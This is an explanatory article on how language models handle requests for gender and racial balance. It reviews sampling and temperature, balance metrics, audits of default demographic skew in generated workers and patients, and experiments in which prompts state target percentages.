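# Asking language models for gender and racial balance: explicit and implicit instructions and why they often fail

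## What it means to ask a model for demographic balance

Text from a language model is demographically balanced when the genders and races of the people the model invents match the shares the user wants. A large language model is a program that produces text one word at a time, having learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which. People use these models to write stories, practice cases for medical students, image descriptions and personas (invented users or workers, each with a name, an age and a life story, who stand in for real people in design and research). The requests often leave gender and race open, and the model fills them in. The distribution that results when the prompt mentions neither is called the default skew, and it may lean heavily towards one group. Users who dislike the result add an instruction, such as a request for half women and half men,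 for realistic demographics or for no stereotypes. Such instructions often fail, partly because of the way a model picks each word.

### Probabilities, draws and temperature

The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a biography begins "The engineer grew up in Ohio, where", and the model gives "he" a probability of 80% and "she" 20%. Over many separate runs, about four biographies in five will describe a man. Later words nearly always agree with the first pronoun, so a single draw determines the gender for the whole text. If the biography opens with a first name, the choice of name determines the gender instead. In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, a draw during the reasoning may determine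 it.

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature *T*, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the split stays at 80–20. At *T* = 0.5 it becomes about 94–6, and at *T* = 2 about 67–33. Near zero, the software picks the more likely word every time. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives the example of unconventional names for a cat, where "Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington" dominates at low temperature and "Zorblax" appears only at high temperature.

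Temperature only adjusts probabilities that the model has already fixed, as Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. If the model ranks "he" above "she", no temperature will reverse that order, and a 99–1 split is still about 91–9 at *T* = 2, the top of the range that Microsoft documents for OpenAI's models. Many recent models do not offer the setting. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that code which sets the temperature can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic had already restricted the setting on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, where any value but the default returns an error. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that the temperature could not be set for GPT-5.6 either.

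### One output and many

Demographic balance is a property of a collection of outputs, so a reader cannot judge it from a single output. One biography of an engineer, for example, cannot show whether a model writes about women and men equally often. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) likewise notes that bias entering through indirect cues such as names often shows only in the distribution of the data, not in individual data points.

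This matters most when a user makes separate calls. A call is one request, which the model answers without seeing its answers to other requests. If 200 calls each include the instruction "half women, half men", the model has no running count and can't correct an imbalance across them. The collection comes out roughly even only if every call behaves like a fair coin toss. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, call this task probabilistic instruction following. Models are often bad at it and tend to collapse, giving the same answer in nearly every call.

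A list request, by contrast, asks for many people in a single call. When a model lists twenty engineers, it computes the twentieth from text that includes the first nineteen, so it can follow a run of men with women. This is closer to keeping a tally than to drawing at random, and *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports very different results for single-call lists and separate calls. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an audit of over 1.5 million invented workers, gave each request its own context window (the stretch of text that a model can draw on) to keep the models from balancing one persona against another.

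Lists have practical limits. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of random number generation, capped its lists at 35 values because models skipped items or stopped early when asked for more. Many products cannot use lists at all. For example, a program that writes one patient case for one student makes a separate call each time.

### Explicit and implicit instructions

The target distribution is the share of each demographic group that the user wants across many outputs. An explicit instruction states this distribution, while an implicit one indicates a demographic goal but leaves the model to infer the proportions. Misaki and Akiba's definition of the task covers both. Each instruction below could follow the request "Write a short biography of an engineer."

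| Added instruction | Kind | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| "Make the engineer a woman in 50% of cases and a man in 50%." | Explicit | A random choice at the stated odds |
| "Keep the biographies balanced across genders." | Implicit, borderline | A reading of "balanced", then the choice |
| "Match the real demographics of US engineers." | Implicit | The workforce figures, then the choice |
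| "Avoid stereotypes." | Implicit | A notion of what is stereotyped, some proportions, then the choice |

"Balanced across genders" is a borderline case. Most people would take it to mean half and half, but it counts as implicit because it gives no figures. It could also mean, for instance, that both genders should appear, or that women should appear more often than they usually do. In a prompt for a single biography, it is hard to say what the phrase means.

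An instruction can therefore fail because the model infers the wrong proportions, or because it has the right ones but doesn't produce them. Stating the percentages in the instruction prevents the first failure but not the second.

In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested wordings much like those in the table. They asked eight models for scripts and other media about people doing 22 jobs and household tasks. One version of the prompt added "include diverse and balanced representation across genders". Another told the model to "match the actual demographics" of people in the role in the country named, and a third said "do not default to a male protagonist". All three are implicit. The third sets no proportion, so a model could satisfy it by never choosing a male protagonist.

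Studies also use "explicit" and "implicit" in senses that have nothing to do with whether a prompt states a percentage, which makes the literature easy to misread. Kazemi and colleagues themselves use "explicit" for asking a model outright who usually does a job, and "implicit" for asking, without mentioning gender, for a script about someone doing that job. *A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output* (2025) applies the words to biases, with explicit ones appearing in the model's direct statements and implicit ones in tasks such as sorting words into pairs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance*, a prompt that tells the model it is a woman is explicit and a prompt that names it María is implicit. *It's How You Ask* (2026) nearly reverses this, treating the name at the end of a user's message as an explicit cue and the user's writing style as the implicit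 one.

### Three possible targets

Parity gives every group the same share. A workforce target matches the make-up of the people who do the job, and a population target matches the make-up of the country. Van der Linden and colleagues use a similar typology of representation, taken from research on image search by Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015). Its "reality" model mirrors real-world data, its "balanced" model represents groups equally, and its "stereotype" model exaggerates existing imbalances.

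The same outputs can meet one target and miss another. US labour statistics put women at 15% of engineers, so a set of engineer biographies with 15% women would match the workforce but fall 35 percentage points short of parity. In van der Linden and colleagues' audit, Google's Gemini 2.5 made 78% of its engineers women when given no instruction about balance. That is 28 points above parity and 63 above the workforce share.

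Population share and parity are nearly the same for gender, since women are about half of the population, but they differ for race. Parity among the four groups in that audit (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) would make a quarter of lawyers Black. In the labour statistics, about 5% of lawyers are Black, and the Black share of the population is between those two figures.

Anyone who sets a workforce target also has to choose a place and a data source. In a survey of 695 people by Kazemi and colleagues, respondents in the United States strongly associated secretaries with women, while respondents in India associated them with men. Official figures can be inaccurate because labour-force surveys undercount women in informal work. Accurate figures still only describe the workforce, and Van der Linden and colleagues decline to treat the US statistics as a standard of fairness because they reflect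 past inequities. Kazemi and colleagues regard the choice of target as a value judgement for the people who deploy the models, policymakers and the affected communities, but an implicit instruction leaves much of that choice to the model.

### Measuring a miss

Total variation distance (TV) expresses how far a set of outputs lies from its target. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the produced share *p* and the wanted share *q* of each group *i*:

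$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If a user wants 200 biographies split evenly between men and women, and 150 describe men, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Each differs from its target by 0.25, so TV is 0.25. This is also the fraction of biographies (50 of 200) whose subject's gender would have to change to reach the target. If all 200 describe men, TV is 0.5, the highest possible value when the target is parity between two groups. TV reaches 1 only when the output and the target don't overlap, as when the user wants only women and gets only men. Jang and colleagues computed TV over 200 calls and counted anything above 0.20 as a failure, which for a target of parity means a split more uneven than 70–30.

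The measure has some blind spots:

- It ignores direction. A set with 150 women scores the same 0.25 as a set with 150 men, so a correction that overshoots can leave TV unchanged.
- It is lenient towards collapse when the target is itself uneven. Two hundred male engineers score only 0.15 against the 15% workforce share, though not one woman appears.
- Pooling can hide a failure. If every engineer is a man and every nurse a woman, equal numbers of each give a TV of 0 overall and 0.5 within each job.
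- It assumes that each person falls into one group. US labour statistics let people belong to more than one race, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

Chance alone also produces some distance. A perfect sampler, for which every call is a fair coin toss, gives between 6 and 14 men in 20 calls about 96% of the time, and exactly 10 only about 18% of the time. Getting 13 men in 20 is therefore weak evidence of imbalance, but getting 20 is strong evidence, since a fair coin would do that about once in a million attempts. Sampling noise shrinks with more calls. At parity, a perfect sampler's average TV is about 0.09 with 20 calls and 0.03 with 200, and about 96% of 200-call samples contain between 86 and 114 men.

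Random deviation from the target shares grows with the number of groups. As a baseline for their models, Misaki and Akiba had an ordinary random number generator draw 100 answers at the exact odds in each of ten runs. Its average distance from those odds, on a related measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, was about seven times as large with nine options as with a fair coin. Race usually means four or more categories, so judging balance takes more outputs for race than for gender.

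### Reading gender and race from the output

Computing a group's share of a model's outputs requires deciding who in them is a woman, or Black, or Hispanic. In English, pronouns are the simplest evidence of gender, but they don't indicate race, and they don't help when a character speaks in the first person. Some languages, including Persian, have no gendered pronouns. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), a study of stereotypes in Persian, asked models to suggest a name for a person in a given field and inferred gender from the first name. However, some first names are used for both sexes, and surnames are weak evidence of race.

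Researchers don't have to guess a person's gender or race if the model states them. Van der Linden and colleagues had the models fill in a form with fields for gender and ethnicity, which let them count well over a million personas. But a form requires the model to name a category that a story might have left open, and the labels do not capture stereotypes in the accompanying names and biographies. The comparison with labour statistics also limited the audit to two genders and four racial groups. Although the form allowed several races for one person, fewer than 1% of the personas had more than one.

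For longer texts, researchers often use a second model as a classifier. Kazemi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini decide whether a script had a single protagonist and, if so, that person's gender. When two human readers had both settled on a gender, the classifier agreed with them 97% of the time. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong labels, was 0.97 for scripts with a single protagonist but 0.75 when it also had to identify those scripts. Scripts about groups, characters of unstated gender and refusals all received the same neutral score, so a model that writes about groups can get the same average as one that alternates between men and women. For images, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) codes apparent gender and skin tone. Skin tone is easier to see than race, but it varies widely within races and overlaps between them.

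## Audits of what models produce when nothing is asked

Researchers audit a model by sending it the same neutral request many times and counting who appears in the answers. The request specifies a job or an illness but not gender or race, so the counts show the default skew that an added instruction has to correct. Audits cannot show whether an instruction would work, because the requests include none. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025) deliberately used no demographic steering so that others could measure later corrections against a baseline.

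### Workers in 41 occupations

Van der Linden and colleagues ran the largest of these audits. They sent GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium a one-line request for a profile of a worker in the United States, naming only the job. Each profile gave a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. At default settings, each model produced 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek, which produced 1,000. (These figures add up to about 1.27 million profiles, though the paper reports 1.5 million.) The researchers compared the profiles with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

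For each occupation, van der Linden and colleagues computed the share of profiles that belonged to the most common gender and the share that belonged to the most common racial group. The table shows the median of each share across the 41 occupations. The last column is an estimate of how far each model's share of White workers falls below the real share in a typical occupation.

| Model | Commonest gender | Commonest racial group | Shortfall of White workers |
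|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% | 18 points |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% | 35 points |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% | 24 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% | 44 points |

In the typical occupation, then, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. Van der Linden and colleagues also measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which depends on the share *p* of each group *i*:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

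With two genders, entropy runs from 0, when everyone has the same gender, to 1, when the split is even. An occupation with 15% women scores 0.61, and one with 1% women scores 0.08. The real occupations averaged 0.66, compared with 0.45 for Gemini, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Mistral.

The gender a model repeats for an occupation is usually the majority in the real job, but not always. In 27 of the 164 pairs of occupation and model (16%), the model's majority gender was the opposite of the real one. Twenty of these reversals gave women the majority in an occupation where most workers are men, and seven went the other way. Women hold 23% of chefs' jobs, yet all four models made between 59% and 100% of chefs women. Three of the four also made most chemists and doctors women. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten, and made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the real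 workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that safety training overcorrected some models, though their audit could not test this.

In other occupations, such as truck driver, construction worker and electrician, the models exaggerated men's existing majority. Overall averages are a poor summary of this mixed pattern. A simple average over occupations puts women slightly above their workforce share, while a regression that pools the four models puts them 6 percentage points below it in a typical occupation.

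The models' errors were larger for race. On average, they underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9 relative to their real shares, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. The gap for Black workers is proportionally much larger than the gap for White workers, because their real share is far smaller. Black workers were almost absent from most occupations, apart from a few such as security guard and bus driver. For individual occupations, Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points, and all four models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers by about 48 points.

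Gemini's results show that variety and accuracy need separate measures. Entropy measures how evenly the racial groups are mixed, and its maximum for four groups is 2. Gemini averaged 1.26, close to the workforce's 1.32, so it mixed the groups about as much as real workplaces do. But it also had the largest shortfall of White workers. In some jobs it hardly mixed the groups at all, making 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic.

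The four models have similar defaults even though they come from companies in the United States, China and France, so a user who dislikes one model's defaults may find much the same in another. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared training text, but they used only one prompt and accept that its wording may be the cause instead.

### Patients

Medical teachers use language models to write vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients. Disease statistics are a natural target for the mix of patients, since the share of women or of Black people varies by illness. For *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 36,000 vignettes from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They wrote ten versions of the request for each of 18 illnesses, specifying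 a US population, and ran every version 100 times per model. The table gives the median difference from published US statistics across the 18 illnesses, in percentage points.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +44 | +31 |
| White patients | −8 | −21 |
| Hispanic patients | −14 | −9 |
| Asian patients | −5 | −4 |
| Women | −27 | −23 |

Results varied widely around these medians. DeepSeek-R1's share of Asian patients ranged from 35 points too low to 47 points too high, depending on the illness. At least one racial group was more than 20 points off in 14 of the 18 illnesses for o3-mini and in 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Gender was that far off in 10 illnesses for o3-mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1. Zack and colleagues had used the same method on GPT-4 in 2024 and found 12 illnesses over the threshold for race and 12 for gender, so the newer reasoning models were no better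 overall. The comparison is loose because Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from that publication and did not rerun the model.

GPT-4 also tended to repeat one kind of patient. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) note that 97% of GPT-4's rheumatoid arthritis patients were women, against about 66% in reality. They found similar behaviour in OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Women made up 98% of its patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease (about 64% in reality), and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis (about 76% in reality).

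In generated heart disease cases, the patient is usually a man. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) generated 15,000 cases with each of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, covering 15 cardiovascular conditions. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o overrepresented men in 11, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four. Men made up 93% of GPT-4o's heart attack patients, compared with about 61% of real ones. GPT-4's heart failure cases were 90% male and its hypertension cases 88% male, although both conditions affect men and women about equally, so exaggeration of a real male majority cannot explain those two results. Krieger and colleagues point to the training text, since medical writing on heart disease has long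 underrepresented women.

Veenhuizen and O'Malley asked two models for patients in the United Kingdom and inferred gender and ethnicity from the names. They collected 250 patients from GPT-3.5 and 250 from a model they call GPT-4-mini, whose version date is that of GPT-4o mini. Men made up 64.7% of GPT-3.5's patients and 92.8% of GPT-4-mini's, compared with 49% in the 2021 census. GPT-4-mini used only nine combinations of first name and surname. It called 186 patients John and gave 211 the surname Smith. Neither model produced anyone under 25 or over 56. The software that estimated ethnicity put 74.4% of GPT-3.5's patients in the White British group, exactly the census share, and none in any Asian or Black group. It could not classify GPT-4-mini's patients because there were too few different names.

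### Skewed averages and repeated answers

These audits found two faults. One is a skewed average, as when a model produces too many Black patients across all illnesses. The other is collapse within a single job or illness, where nearly everyone the model describes has the same gender or race. Either can occur without the other, although for gender they are closely connected. If a model gives nearly all workers in each occupation the same gender, its overall share of women is roughly the share of profiles in occupations where its default is a woman. An instruction could then bring the average to 50% just by switching whole occupations from men to women.

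DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests how a moderate real difference becomes a near-uniform output. Docking and colleagues read a sample of this reasoning covering 20 vignettes. When the model chose a patient's race or gender, it used phrases such as "more prevalent in" but gave no figures. If two thirds of the people with an illness are women, a model that picks the more typical gender in every call will produce only women. Docking and colleagues suggest that an instruction to match the disease statistics, or a prompt that includes earlier cases, might help, but they tested neither.

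Collapse also limits what an instruction can achieve if it changes the odds by the same factor in every occupation. If an instruction multiplied the odds of a woman by four, an occupation with 20% women would reach parity, one with 1% would rise only to about 4%, and one already balanced would become 80% female.

### The direction of the skew

The default skew also changes direction with the model and the request, which makes any standard correction harder. Two studies found that models asked to invent workers produced mostly women. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 for biographies and personas in 63 occupations. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the opening of a story about a worker in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women made up at least 80%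 of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. But *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports a slight majority of men in 360 stories GPT-3.5 wrote about workers.

Results differ again when the request mentions no job. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the people who gave the answers. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) covers 23,800 stories that six models wrote about animals. The table compares some of these results with those for patients.

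| Model | Request | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Personas from questionnaire answers | 91% women | Amidei and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | Biographies and personas of workers | More women than men | Mickel and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | Stories about workers | 48% women | *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* |
| GPT-3.5 | UK patients | 65% men | Veenhuizen and O’Malley |
| GPT-4o | Personas from questionnaire answers | 45% men, 26% women, 29% non-binary | Amidei and colleagues |
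| GPT-4o | Openings of stories about workers | Mostly women | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Heart attack patients | 93% men | Krieger and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | Stories about animals | 65% masculine, 2% feminine, the rest neutral | *Neutrality Bites* |

The 91% figure may partly reflect the questionnaire answers, which came from an earlier simulation of a group that was 79% female and may have carried traces of gender. However, GPT-4o received the same answers and made only 26% of its personas women. It also made 99% of all its personas White. Small changes in the input could change its results a lot. When Amidei and colleagues altered the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that covers hostility and disregard for convention, GPT-4o's share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89%.

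An instruction such as "include more women" would therefore improve the gender balance in GPT-4o's heart attack cases but worsen it in its story openings, which already favor women. Kazemi and colleagues found a male skew in scripts and other media, even though the same models followed local patterns when asked directly who does a job. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that women's share of the images from four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion is 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce.

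Results also vary with a model's release year, though not in a steady direction. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, made 82% of the main characters men in Chen and colleagues' test. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek and Dockum, 2023) found that four models were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that fitted the stereotype of a person's gender than one that did not. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested leaned heavily towards women, and in Mickel and colleagues' study GPT-4o mini produced more women than the older GPT-3.5.

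A higher share of women has not weakened the link between gender and job. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) measured that link in 120,000 personas from 12 models, on a scale where 0 means that gender and occupation are unrelated and anything above 1 counts as a very strong link. GPT-3.5 scored 1.00, GPT-4 0.80, GPT-4o 0.94, GPT-4.1 1.00 and GPT-5 1.07. The link was strong even though the prompt asked for "20 diverse user profiles" at a time, which is a list request with a mild implicit instruction.

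### Where the skew enters in training

A common explanation for the surplus of women is post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Chen and colleagues favour it because GPT-2 XL, which had no such training, wrote mostly about men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the surplus.

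Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, made a closer comparison in October 2026. They studied the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. The base model has learned only to continue text. Three further stages follow:

- supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers
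- preference training on pairs of better and worse answers
- reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check

Gadhia and colleagues asked each of the four versions for life stories of people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender, and collected 9,600 stories. A second model identified the main character's gender in each story. It was correct 90.5% of the time on stories where the character's gender was known.

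In a check of 84 occupations, the base model gave nearly all of them a higher female share than the labour statistics do, so the skew towards women began before post-training. Post-training increased it, with the largest step at fine-tuning. Compared with the base model, the odds of a woman were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. An odds ratio of 3.14 would turn a 50% share of women into 76%, and a 20% share into 44%.

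The fine-tuning data do not explain that step. In those data, words for women, such as "she" and "mother", occur only 7.7% more often than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations refer to men. Balancing the gendered words in the training examples would therefore not guarantee balanced stories.

Part of the jump at fine-tuning may come from a change in prompt format. The base model cannot follow instructions, so it received the opening of a story to complete, while the later versions received a request. The estimates for the three later stages also have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the evidence for a rise above the base model is much stronger than the evidence for a rise from one later stage to the next.

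Occupation affected the share of women far more than the training stage did. The odds that the person was a woman were over a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. Post-training raised the share of women across occupations, but the occupations with the lowest shares stayed lowest.

### Who appears and how they are described

Chen and colleagues also found that their ten models kept jobs in a roughly stereotypical order. They ranked the 106 occupations by the share of men in the stories and compared this ranking with one from labour statistics and one from people's ratings, published in 2003, of how male or female each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Every model's ranking was closer to the ratings than to the statistics. For GPT-4o mini, tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.59 with the statistics,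 though for GPT-4o the difference was only 0.03. The models still wrote about far more women than would be expected from either the statistics or the ratings.

Descriptions can also stay stereotyped when women are in the majority. Mickel and colleagues identified the words that distinguished women from men in biographies and personas whose prompts left gender open. They did the same for texts whose prompts specified gender, then compared the two sets of words by meaning. In every occupation and model with enough texts of both kinds, descriptions of each gender were similar whether or not the prompt had specified it. For engineers in GPT-4o mini, "empowered" and "young" distinguished the women, while "startup" and "technical" distinguished the men. Across many occupations, words about empathy, yoga, inspiration, advocacy and diversity were associated with women, and words about sports with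 men. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini, the share of women rose, and so did the similarity between descriptions written with and without a specified gender.

Counts are a limited measure of success. If a user asks for 200 engineers, half of them women, and the model returns exactly 100 women, the set's total variation distance from the target is 0, even if the descriptions describe the men as founding companies and the women mainly as inspiring others. Mickel and colleagues warn that raising the number of women without changing the descriptions may simply spread more of the stereotypes.

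In Gadhia and colleagues' tests of OLMo 3, however, the difference between men and women depended on whether the prompt stated the gender. When the model chose the gender itself, they found little sign that post-training affected the variety or tone of stories about women and men differently. When the prompt stated the gender, post-training made stories about men more varied in content at every stage. Stories about women gained less variety after fine-tuning, and their gain was not statistically significant in the two later versions. This difference matters for anyone who balances a set of stories by naming the gender in each prompt.

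The gender gap in the salaries that models generate is smaller than the real one. In the US occupations that van der Linden and colleagues could compare, men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women. The median gap was zero for three of the four models they tested and $750 for Gemini.

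## Experiments that state percentages for gender or race

Few experiments have tested whether models produce the gender or racial percentages that an instruction states. *HACHIMI* (2026) compares the gender mix of a finished set of student personas with a quota, but it tests a pipeline of several AI agents, not an instruction in a single prompt. Of the two most informative tests, one covers pronouns in single sentences and the other covers short descriptions of people for image generators. Neither covers résumés, patient cases or full-length stories, so conclusions about those are extrapolations.

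### Stated odds for a single pronoun

In the pronoun test from *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic models that are now several generations old filled in a missing pronoun. In one sentence, a nurse tells a patient that "_ shift would be ending in an hour". The sentences came from Winogender, a test set covering 60 occupations, and the blank always referred to the worker. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to "her", "his" and "their". At temperature 1, these probabilities are the shares that a long run of separate calls would produce, so the researchers didn't need to collect thousands of answers.

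Each question came in four versions:

| Condition | What the prompt added |
|---|---|
| Question only | Nothing |
| Instruction | A request for an answer that "is not biased and does not involve gender stereotyping" |
| Instruction with reasoning | The same request, after which the model wrote about how to avoid stereotypes before it answered |
| Stated percentages | A request for, say, "a 90% chance that you use female pronouns" and a 10% chance of male ones |

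Only the last condition is an explicit instruction. Its figures changed with each occupation to match the share of women in US labour statistics.

Ganguli and colleagues tested models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The main pronoun results come from models trained with 50 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. For each model, the researchers computed the correlation, across occupations, between the probability of a female pronoun and the actual share of women in the occupation.

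When the models were given only the question, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size, so the pronouns partly followed the real workforce. Asking for an unbiased answer lowered the correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. When the largest model also reasoned first, the correlation fell to about 0. That model had mostly switched to "their" and split the remaining probability about evenly between "her" and "his".

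When the prompt stated percentages, the correlation in the largest model rose to nearly 1. The model was also well calibrated. If the prompt asked for a 90% chance of a female pronoun, the model gave it a probability of roughly 90%. A language model can therefore turn a percentage in a prompt into a matching probability, at least when the choice is a single word and the model has had little post-training.

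### Correlation and calibration

A correlation near 1 would not have been enough to show this. Let *q* be the stated share of women for an occupation *j*, and *p* the probability that the model gives to a female pronoun. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (q_j-\bar q)(p_j-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (q_j-\bar q)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (p_j-\bar p)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages over occupations. Subtracting the averages removes any constant error, and the division removes any difference in scale. What remains is how closely the points follow a rising straight line, however shallow. Calibration is stricter, because it requires *p* to equal *q* in every occupation.

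Suppose a user states targets of 10%, 50% and 90% women for three occupations. The table compares three models that might respond.

| Model's behaviour | Women produced | Correlation | Mean TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10%, 50%, 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Muted | 40%, 50%, 60% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Collapsed | 0%, 100%, 100% | 0.87 | 0.23 |

The muted model moves in the right direction but only a quarter as far as it should. Its total variation distances are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, an average of 0.2, yet its correlation is perfect. The collapsed model uses a single pronoun for each occupation and still has a correlation of 0.87.

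A correlation of 0 is just as ambiguous, because it could come from an even split in every occupation, neutral pronouns throughout, or a model that almost never writes "she".

Longer training affected calibration much more than correlation. Ganguli and colleagues continued RLHF to 1,000 steps and found no clear effect on the correlation in any condition, but the longer-trained models tended to put all their probability on one gendered pronoun. At 300 steps, the largest model still had a correlation of about 1 with the stated percentages, though it matched them less well than at 50 steps. In the reasoning condition, it gave almost no probability to female pronouns for any occupation.

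Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to long RLHF, which tends to make a model's output less varied, and they don't think it changes their overall conclusions. Their main claim, that instructions can steer a large model towards different ideas of fairness, still holds. But a user who needs 10% of carpenters to be women has a stricter requirement, and the longer-trained model was less likely to meet it.

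More training did help on another of their tests, the Bias Benchmark for QA, in which every question had one right answer. Some questions give too little information to tell, for example, whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, so the correct answer is "can't be determined". In the largest model, a request to avoid stereotypes reduced the bias score by about 43%, and adding reasoning reduced it by about 84%. Further RLHF lowered the score in every condition. On those questions, a model can be right every time with the same answer, whereas meeting a target of 10% women requires it to use different pronouns in different calls.

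### An overshoot in admissions decisions

Ganguli and colleagues' third experiment shows how a correction can overshoot. The prompt came from a law professor deciding whether to admit a student to a popular class, and gave the student's race, sex, test score and grades. The researchers changed only the race, from Black to white, and compared the model's probability of recommending admission. One version of the prompt asked for recommendations that were fair and "in no way based on the race or gender" of the student. Another also had the model reason about fairness first.

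The table gives the probability of admission for Black students minus the probability for white students, in percentage points. A negative number means Black students are less likely to be admitted, and race-blind decisions would give 0.

| Model size | RLHF steps | Prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion | 800 | Question only | −15 |
| 52 billion | 800 | Race-blind instruction | +5 |
| 175 billion | 800 | Question only | −3 |
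| 175 billion | 800 | Race-blind instruction with reasoning | +7 |
| 175 billion | 50 | Race-blind instruction | −15 |
| 175 billion | 600 | Race-blind instruction | About 0 |
| 175 billion | 1,000 | Race-blind instruction | +10 |

The instruction contained no percentage, but its target was clear, since a decision that ignores race must give both applicants the same chance. Given the same instruction, the largest model showed a large gap after 50 steps of training, none after 600, and a gap in favour of Black applicants after 1,000. A wording that works on one version of a model may therefore overcorrect on the next. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on whether favouring Black applicants is wrong, and note that it may be desirable where the law allows decisions that correct for past injustice. The experiment also differs from asking a model to invent people, because the model judged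 applicants whose race the prompt stated.

### Census figures in separate calls

The most direct recent test is in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, which asked six models 1,000 times each, in separate calls, to write a text-to-image prompt describing a person in a coat. The request stated US census figures for gender (49.5% male, 50.5% female) and race (57.5% White, 20.0% Hispanic, 12.6% Black, 6.5% Asian and 3.4% other). It also specified a distribution of heights and equal odds for seven coat colours, and told the model to sample each attribute independently. Five of the models were also tested separately on one attribute at a time.

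In the table, the target for women is 50.5%. The race columns give total variation distance, calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Women, four attributes | Women, gender only | Race TV, four attributes | Race TV, race only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25% | Not tested | 0.39 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40% | 48% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 98% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 97% | 0.24 | 0.38 |
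| Llama 4 Scout | 97% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 99.8% | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Only DeepSeek's gender-only result was close enough to the target for chance to explain the difference. Four of the five models in the gender-only test wrote almost exclusively about women, although the prompt asked for a nearly even split. All four had been closer to parity when they also had to choose race, height and colour, so reducing the number of attributes did not make the task easier for them.

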